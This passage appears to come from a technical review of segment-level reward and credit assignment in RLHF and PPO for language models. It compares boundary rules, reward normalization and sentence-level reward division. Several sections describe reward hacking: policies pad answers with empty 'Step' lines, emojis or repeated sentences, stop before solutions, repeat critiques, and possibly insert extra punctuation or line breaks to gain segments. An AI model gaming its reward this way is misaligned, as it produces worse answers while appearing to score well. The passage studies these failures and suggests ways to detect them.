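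The entropy rule has a large lead on Geo3K and a moderate one on MathVerse, while the step labels lead on LogicVista by about four questions. The entropy rule cuts at the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, so its segments average only about 3.3 tokens. That is closer to a short phrase than to the coherent reasoning steps Gao and colleagues describe. Segments that end at line breaks are probably many times longer, so the rules in the table differ greatly in how many cuts they make, as well as in where they make them.

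The 30% setting came from a test on Geo3K, where accuracy rose as the share of tokens increased from 10% to 30% and fell beyond that. Choosing the setting on Geo3K may have inflated the result on that benchmark. On four broader benchmarks, with the same setting, the entropy rule averaged 72.4% and the step labels averaged 71.8%.

Gao and colleagues also examined the value function directly and found that large jumps in its predictions were more common at high-entropy tokens than elsewhere. This supports the idea that high entropy marks places where the expected reward changes, although the jumps could partly be prediction errors.

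*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) came closer to a fair test by keeping the number of cuts the same. The policy writes a search request, extracts useful facts from the results and then answers the question. The natural boundaries fall between these steps. A value function predicts the chance of a correct answer at each boundary, and a segment's advantage is the change in this prediction from its start to its end.

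On MuSiQue, whose questions need several searches, a 3-billion-parameter model got 21.1% right with cuts at these natural boundaries, 15.6% with cuts at line breaks and 13.9% with cuts at random tokens. On HotpotQA, moving the cuts to line breaks lowered the score from 40.4% to 35.1%. On GSM8K the scores were almost equal, 87.2% and 86.8%. The model could already answer most GSM8K questions without a tool, and an answer without a tool call is a single segment under the natural rule.

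This is good evidence that placement can matter, but tool use is a special case. A search result adds information the policy didn't write, so the chance of success can jump at one identifiable point. A cut elsewhere mixes the quality of the request with the quality of the extraction. Most chat answers have no such point. Line breaks, a more realistic rule for prose, beat random cuts by only 1.7 points on MuSiQue. Kumar and colleagues matched the number of segments but not their lengths, and they acknowledge that the test isn't independent of one of their other ablations.

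Two other comparisons favor content-based cuts over equal ones. *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how the policy's probability of the known correct answer changes across each segment. It got better results by balancing the number of high-entropy tokens per segment than by splitting the solution into six equal parts. Equal parts don't vary in length, though, so the two versions differ in length variation as well as in where the cuts fall.

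In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), the model scored 58.7 on the AIME 2024 math competition when trained with fixed windows, 61.6 with cuts chosen by a language model, and 61.3 with cuts at line breaks and words like "Therefore", with limits on segment length. The competition has only 30 problems, so each of these gaps is worth less than one problem. Using a language model to choose the cuts increased training time from 19 hours to 35 and scored only 0.3 points higher than the simple rule.

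A newer proposal lets the policy mark its own boundaries as it writes. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that fixed-length and entropy-based cuts risk producing incomplete segments because the model didn't choose them. The argument is reasonable but needs to be tested in training. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), which studies boundaries that agents declare, states that it has no evidence that training on them produces a better policy.

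### Separating placement from length

Boundary placement probably matters somewhat, and the evidence is strongest where a boundary falls at a sudden change in the chance of success. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary prose scored by a learned reward model. Yin and colleagues' cutoff test changed both the number and position of the cuts at once, and Chai and colleagues tried random windows only with a response-level reward model.

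The missing control is the one suggested earlier for parse-tree cuts: random cuts with the same distribution of segment lengths. The clause segments in the whale answer have 5, 4, 4 and 10 tokens, and shuffling those lengths might give:

```
Clause cuts (5, 4, 4, 10):
[Whales are mammals.] [They breathe air,] [nurse their young,]
[and weigh about 2.5 kg at birth.]

Shuffled lengths (10, 4, 5, 4):
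[Whales are mammals. They breathe air, nurse] [their young, and]
[weigh about 2.5] [kg at birth.]
```

Both versions have four segments, so a plain average over segments has the same number of terms, and GAE over segments has the same number of decisions. But the shuffled version separates "2.5" from "kg" and "nurse" from "their young".

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a control of this type, though for an agent's steps rather than cuts in text. The method scores each step by how critical it seems and uses the score to decide how much of the credit should be specific to that step. Randomly shuffling the scores among the steps lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.5%. Treating all steps alike gave 93.1%, so misplaced scores were worse than none. A text experiment should include the undivided response as a baseline,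 since badly placed cuts might also be worse than no cuts.

For reward segments, researchers would need to train a separate reward model on the shuffled cuts so that unfamiliar stopping points don't distort the result. If a response has only two or three segments, shuffling may leave its cuts where they were. Drawing segment lengths from other responses of similar size would avoid this.

A companion test could merge neighboring clauses in pairs, which would halve the number of segments while keeping every boundary at the end of a clause. Researchers could compare that version with shuffled segments of the same merged lengths. Comparing all four versions would show how much of a rule's benefit comes from the number of cuts and how much from their position. It would also show whether position matters less as segments get longer, as Guo and colleagues assume when they switch to 600-token windows.

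## How boundaries affect training stability and response length

A policy rewarded for each segment can increase its total reward by writing better segments or more of them. The boundary rule determines how many segments a text contains, so it also affects how long the policy's answers become.

### Averages in reward training, sums in PPO

Yin and colleagues train their reward model on the average of a response's segment scores, but their PPO stage maximizes the sum. Suppose every segment scores +0.3. A response with 10 segments and one with 20 both average 0.3, so the reward model rates them equally. In PPO, the first receives a reward of 3 and the second receives 6. The policy can double its reward by generating twice as many segments, although nothing in the preference data favored the longer answer.

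This incentive applies wherever the response could end, because continuing adds about 0.3 reward per segment and stopping adds none. Once the value function predicts those future rewards, the token that ends the response has a negative advantage, and PPO makes it less probable.

The +0.3 is also arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every segment score raises the averages of both responses in a pair equally and leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. Two reward models could predict preferences equally well while one scores a typical segment at +0.3 and the other at −0.3. In PPO, the first would encourage long answers and the second short ones.

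The boundary rule sets the strength of this effect. If a typical segment scores +0.3 under every rule, 100 extra tokens of typical text earn:

| Boundary rule | Extra segments | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five-token windows | 20 | 6 |
| Entropy segments averaging 10 tokens | 10 | 3 |
| Sentences averaging 20 tokens | 5 | 1.5 |
| No internal boundaries | 0 | 0 |

The KL penalty does little to restrain this at the weight of 0.01 that Yin and colleagues used. The penalty on a ten-token segment cancels a reward of 0.3 only when the policy makes each token, on average, about 20 times as likely as the SFT model does. Their cap of 1,024 tokens per response is a firmer limit.

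### Centering the rewards

The usual remedy is to subtract the average segment score, so that adding typical segments doesn't change the total reward. This weakens the incentive to write more segments but doesn't remove it, because segments that score above average still add to the total. The incentive may also return as the policy improves. Yin and colleagues estimate the averages before PPO starts, from 60,000 samples of their preference data, so the improved policy's typical segment should score above them. A policy whose segments score below average has an incentive to stop early.

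A single average also ignores where a segment falls in the response. Yin and colleagues found that opening segments, such as greetings, tend to score lower than later ones. Subtracting the global average gives these openings clearly negative rewards, which they say discourages the policy from writing necessary opening phrases.

Subtracting the global average could also lengthen answers. Suppose segments at four successive positions typically score 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Their average is 0.8, so the centered rewards are −0.6, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. These add up to 0, but the last three add up to 0.6, so the policy gains reward by continuing after the first segment. Subtracting a separate average at each position would make all four rewards 0 and remove that gain.

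Yin's method does roughly this. It divides a segment's index by the number of segments in the response, then uses the logarithm of that fraction to predict the mean and standard deviation of scores at that position. PPO receives the score minus the predicted mean, divided by the predicted standard deviation. The ablation on Phi3-mini compared this with simpler versions:

| Normalization | AlpacaEval 2.0: length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0: raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0: average length in characters | Arena-Hard: win rate | Arena-Hard: average length in tokens |
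|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 24.1% | 2,446 | 29.9% | 625 |
| Global mean and spread | 17.3% | 22.1% | 2,420 | 31.3% | 639 |
| Mean and spread of last segments | 20.3% | 24.7% | 2,551 | 29.2% | 641 |
| By position | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 593 |

Global centering had almost no effect on length. Normalizing by position produced answers about 7% shorter than global centering, and much higher win rates on AlpacaEval. This fits the explanation that later segments receive too much reward under a global average. The third row fits less well. If last segments score high, subtracting their average should make most rewards negative and shorten the answers, but its answers were the longest of the four. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty, so centering probably explains only part of the results.

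*Cliff* (2026) derives a similar condition for credit within reasoning. The method looks for the first mistake in a wrong solution and can give the tokens before it a fraction of a correct solution's advantage. Lengthening this valid part can't raise the solution's total advantage if the credit per token is no larger than the baseline that the method subtracts. Meeting this condition in practice would require a very small fraction, and the main experiments set it to zero. *Cliff* also notes that a longer valid part may contain reasoning that gets further before failing, rather than padding.

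### Where in the segment the reward goes

Boundaries also matter more or less depending on how a segment's reward reaches its tokens. Yin and colleagues normally split the reward evenly, and they tested two alternatives:

| Placement of a segment's reward | AlpacaEval 2.0: length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0: raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0: average length in characters | Arena-Hard: win rate | Arena-Hard: average length in tokens |
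|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token at the end | 26.0% | 34.5% | 2,666 | 39.1% | 675 |
| Full reward repeated on every token | 26.3% | 23.5% | 1,795 | 23.0% | 512 |
| Split evenly over the tokens | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 593 |

Leaving the reward at the end of the response scored 5.1 points higher on Arena-Hard than splitting it, and higher than anything in the paper's main comparison. It also produced 14% longer answers on Arena-Hard, where the win rates are not corrected for length. The extra length did not help on AlpacaEval, where the raw win rates were equal and the length-controlled rate was 5 points lower. With 500 Arena-Hard prompts, chance could fairly often produce a 3-point gap, so the evidence for either placement is mixed.

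Yin and colleagues noticed that long responses during PPO usually contained a few segments with very negative rewards, which should teach the policy to write shorter responses. They suggest that putting a segment's reward on one token dilutes this signal, while repeating it on every token in the segment makes the punishment too strong. The second claim is straightforward because repetition multiplies a segment's reward by its number of tokens, so a reward of −1 on a 20-token segment becomes −20.

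The first half is less obvious, since an even split and a single final reward have the same total. The difference could come from the λ in PPO's advantage formula. With λ = 0.95, a penalty at the end of a 20-token segment has a weight of 0.38 in the first token's advantage, compared with a total weight of 0.64 if the penalty is spread evenly over the segment. With λ = 1, the two weights would be equal. The effect also depends on the boundary rule, because all three placements are identical for one-token segments and similar for short phrases.

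### Policies that wrote too many steps, or too few

The clearest measurements of this incentive come from math, where process reward models score each step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on the sum of its step scores, plus a reward for a correct answer. During training, its solutions grew substantially in length and number of steps, and its accuracy ended up lower than with the correctness reward alone.

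In one example, the task is to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The policy writes steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which score above 0.9, and then continues with an emoji and the words "ready" and "nothing". The reward model correctly scores these low, between 0.12 and 0.20, but the scores are positive, so each one still adds to the sum, which reached 146.42. Each step scores at most 1, so the response must have had well over 100 steps.

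Averaging the rewards during policy training isn't a complete solution either, because adding copies of a good segment raises the average. Gao and colleagues found this when they edited correct solutions by hand. Once they had repeated the last sentence enough times, the edited solution received a higher length-normalized reward than the original.

Another proposed remedy subtracts a threshold from every step score and caps the result at 0, so steps above the threshold get no reward and steps below it get a penalty. A second uses the differences between adjacent step scores, which keeps the total bounded however many steps there are. Both made training more stable for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

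In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also blame the summing of step rewards. In their example, a response has three steps of preliminary thinking with high scores, followed by six solution steps, several of which are wrong and score negatively. Summing the scores rewards the thinking and penalizes the solution, so the policy can get a higher total by stopping before the solution. They report that training on summed step rewards collapsed almost immediately.

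Their alternative scores a response by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. Steps up to and including the worst one get that score as their return, and later steps get 0. Adding a good step therefore doesn't raise the response's score. Policies trained this way took about 30% as many training steps to match those trained on answer correctness.

Taking the minimum could favor very short responses, because each extra step is another chance of a low score. Cheng and colleagues saw policies that wrote only one step, or none. They don't present the minimum as the sole cause, and for the one-step case they changed how the algorithm computes its baseline. Still, the observation shows that a policy can reduce its number of segments as well as increase it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists too few steps and meaningless repetition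 among common forms of reward hacking, though it seems to rely on the same two papers.

Other researchers have seen rewards for parts of a response rise while results got worse:

- In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards from two kinds of process reward model climbed quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy on math fell.
- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward measured only how many of the reviewers' points it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also penalized unmatched critiques worked for longer, but eventually the model began repeating identical ones.
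- *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents with an extra reward for each turn. After 30 updates, the agents kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Phasing out the turn rewards between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, and the average score on three types of task was then about the same as with outcome rewards alone (0.568 and 0.559).

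None of these experiments used a segment-level reward model trained on human preferences, and none compared boundary rules. Preference rewards could be more vulnerable, because chat responses usually have no correct answer to check against.

### Can a policy move its own boundaries?

A policy can also increase the number of segments in a response without making it much longer, by writing text that the boundary rule cuts more often. No study found so far measures this for preference rewards, so most of the argument here is inference.

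Rules based on punctuation look the easiest to exploit. Under a clause rule, "Boil it for seven minutes" is one segment, and "Boil it, in water, for seven minutes, on the stove" is four. If each fragment scores above zero, the second version receives more reward. The policy that Yin and colleagues trained with cuts at commas, colons and line breaks wrote the longest answers in their main comparison, but they don't report how much punctuation it used. Segment-level rewards can also make answers shorter, as Wu and colleagues' relevance reward did.

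Some evidence suggests that policies can learn to write the marks that separate segments. In Gao's example, the policy kept starting new steps with the word "Step", even when those steps were empty. *Chart-RVR* (2025) rewarded a model for longer reasoning about charts, and in some cases the model padded its output with line breaks. The reward was for length, not segments, but each break could have created a new segment under a rule that cuts at line breaks.

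Fixed windows are harder to manipulate, although they don't prevent padding. Adding "Yes," to the start of the whale answer moves every later cut but barely changes the number of windows.

With entropy cuts, the policy would have to add boundaries by writing text after which the frozen SFT model's next-token entropy is high. Phrases that introduce a name, such as "for example, a town called", do this. The KL penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because the policy incurs no extra penalty on the name itself if its distribution over names matches the SFT model's. It would be penalized only for producing such phrases more often than the SFT model does.

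Entropy cuts probably discourage repetition better than sentence cuts. Once a sentence has appeared several times, the SFT model can usually predict the next copy, so entropy is low and the copies may merge into a few long segments. A sentence rule would count each copy separately. However, merging could also reduce the total penalty for bad text when bad segments have negative rewards. If each bad segment received −0.5, three predictable bad phrases would total −0.5 in one segment but −1.5 in separate segments.

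Researchers could check whether the policy is manipulating segment boundaries by counting segments per 100 tokens during PPO, using both the training rule and a second rule that the policy never trained on. If the count rises only under the training rule, the policy has learned to produce cuts. If it rises under both, the writing style has probably changed for some other reason.

### Dividing a fixed reward among sentences

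*S2T-RLHF*, from July 2026, divides a response-level reward model's score among the response's sentences, so the sentence rewards add up to that score. If a response scores 3, ten sentences get 0.3 each on average and twenty get 0.15. Adding a sentence or splitting one in two raises the total reward only if the response-level model scores the whole response higher. That model may itself score longer answers higher, so a fixed total removes the reward for adding segments but not every incentive to write more.

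To divide the score, the program makes up to three variants of each sentence by deleting a word. It records how each deletion changes the response's score and the sentence's embedding, then fits a vector that describes the sentence's influence on the score. The bargaining step gives each sentence a utility u and a positive coefficient b:

uᵢ = Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) bⱼ, with uᵢbᵢ = 1

Here vᵢ is the influence vector of sentence i. A sentence's share of the reward is its utility divided by the sum of all utilities. If two sentences have unrelated influence vectors of length 2 and 1, the solution is b = (0.5, 1). Their utilities are then 2 and 1, so their shares are two thirds and one third.

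Because all the shares are positive, the method can change how strongly training reinforces each sentence in a response, but it can't reward one sentence and penalize another. If the whale answer has a positive score, the false sentence gets a positive reward along with the true one. The false sentence may even get the larger reward, because a sentence that strongly lowers the score also has a long influence vector.

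The PPO stage computes one advantage for the whole response instead of adding up the sentence rewards. It multiplies that advantage by a weight for each token, with limits on how far the weight can vary. Boundaries still affect individual tokens because a small network trained alongside the policy divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The weights average 1 before the limits apply. If the whale sentences, with 5 and 18 tokens, get equal shares and each share is divided evenly, tokens in the first have a weight of 2.3 and tokens in the second 0.64 before the limits.

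If the average weight is 1, the token advantages of a 200-token response add up to twice those of a 100-token response with the same overall advantage. This weakens one of the paper's theoretical arguments. *S2T-RLHF* argues that a single reward makes long responses dominate the updates, because every token receives it, and that dividing the reward reduces this dependence on length.

The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF and compared the full method with ordinary RLHF and two partial versions. One divided the reward by sentence only, and the other gave sentences equal shares and adjusted only the tokens. Lower values are meant to indicate more stable training:

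| Method | Change in PPO objective, steps 0–1,000 | Change in PPO objective, steps 5,000–6,000 | KL from starting policy, steps 5,000–6,000 | Variance of reward scores, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 | 0.24 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 | 0.40 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 | 0.43 |
| Full method | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.45 |

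The first two columns show the average size of the change in the objective between consecutive measurements. Early in training, this change was about a tenth as large with sentence shares as with ordinary RLHF. Later, the full method led by only 35%, and ordinary RLHF did better on the other two measures. The paper attributes the higher variance of reward scores to the evaluator rather than to unstable updates. That is possible, but it makes the measure hard to use as evidence for stability.

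According to the paper, its results combine three runs, but the reported spreads can't be standard deviations between those runs. For three values that can't be negative, the standard deviation is at most about 1.7 times the mean, but the reported spread for the full method's early change in the objective is 13 times its mean. We therefore can't tell how much the runs differed.

Tests with higher learning rates give some further support for cutting at sentence boundaries. Policies trained with token-only credit moved away from the starting policy faster. In one run at a learning rate of 0.00001, the reward of policies trained with ABC and SCAR stayed below zero for much of training, while S2T's remained fairly steady. This comparison comes from a single run and covers whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sentence boundaries.

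GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method's responses to those of ordinary RLHF in about 53% of comparisons and preferred ordinary RLHF's in 36.5%. The result against SCAR was close, at about 48% to 43%. When every sentence received an equal share and the rest of the method stayed the same, the win rate against ordinary RLHF was 51.4%, compared with 53.3% for the bargained shares in the same test. Bargaining therefore seems to add little to the win rate. Estimating each sentence's influence accounts for most of the 82% increase in time per training step.

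The preference results don't include response lengths, so we can't tell whether fixing the total kept answers shorter. A direct test would train two policies with the same segment-level reward model, one on the sum of its scores and the other on its scores rescaled to a fixed total, and compare how their response lengths and segment counts change.
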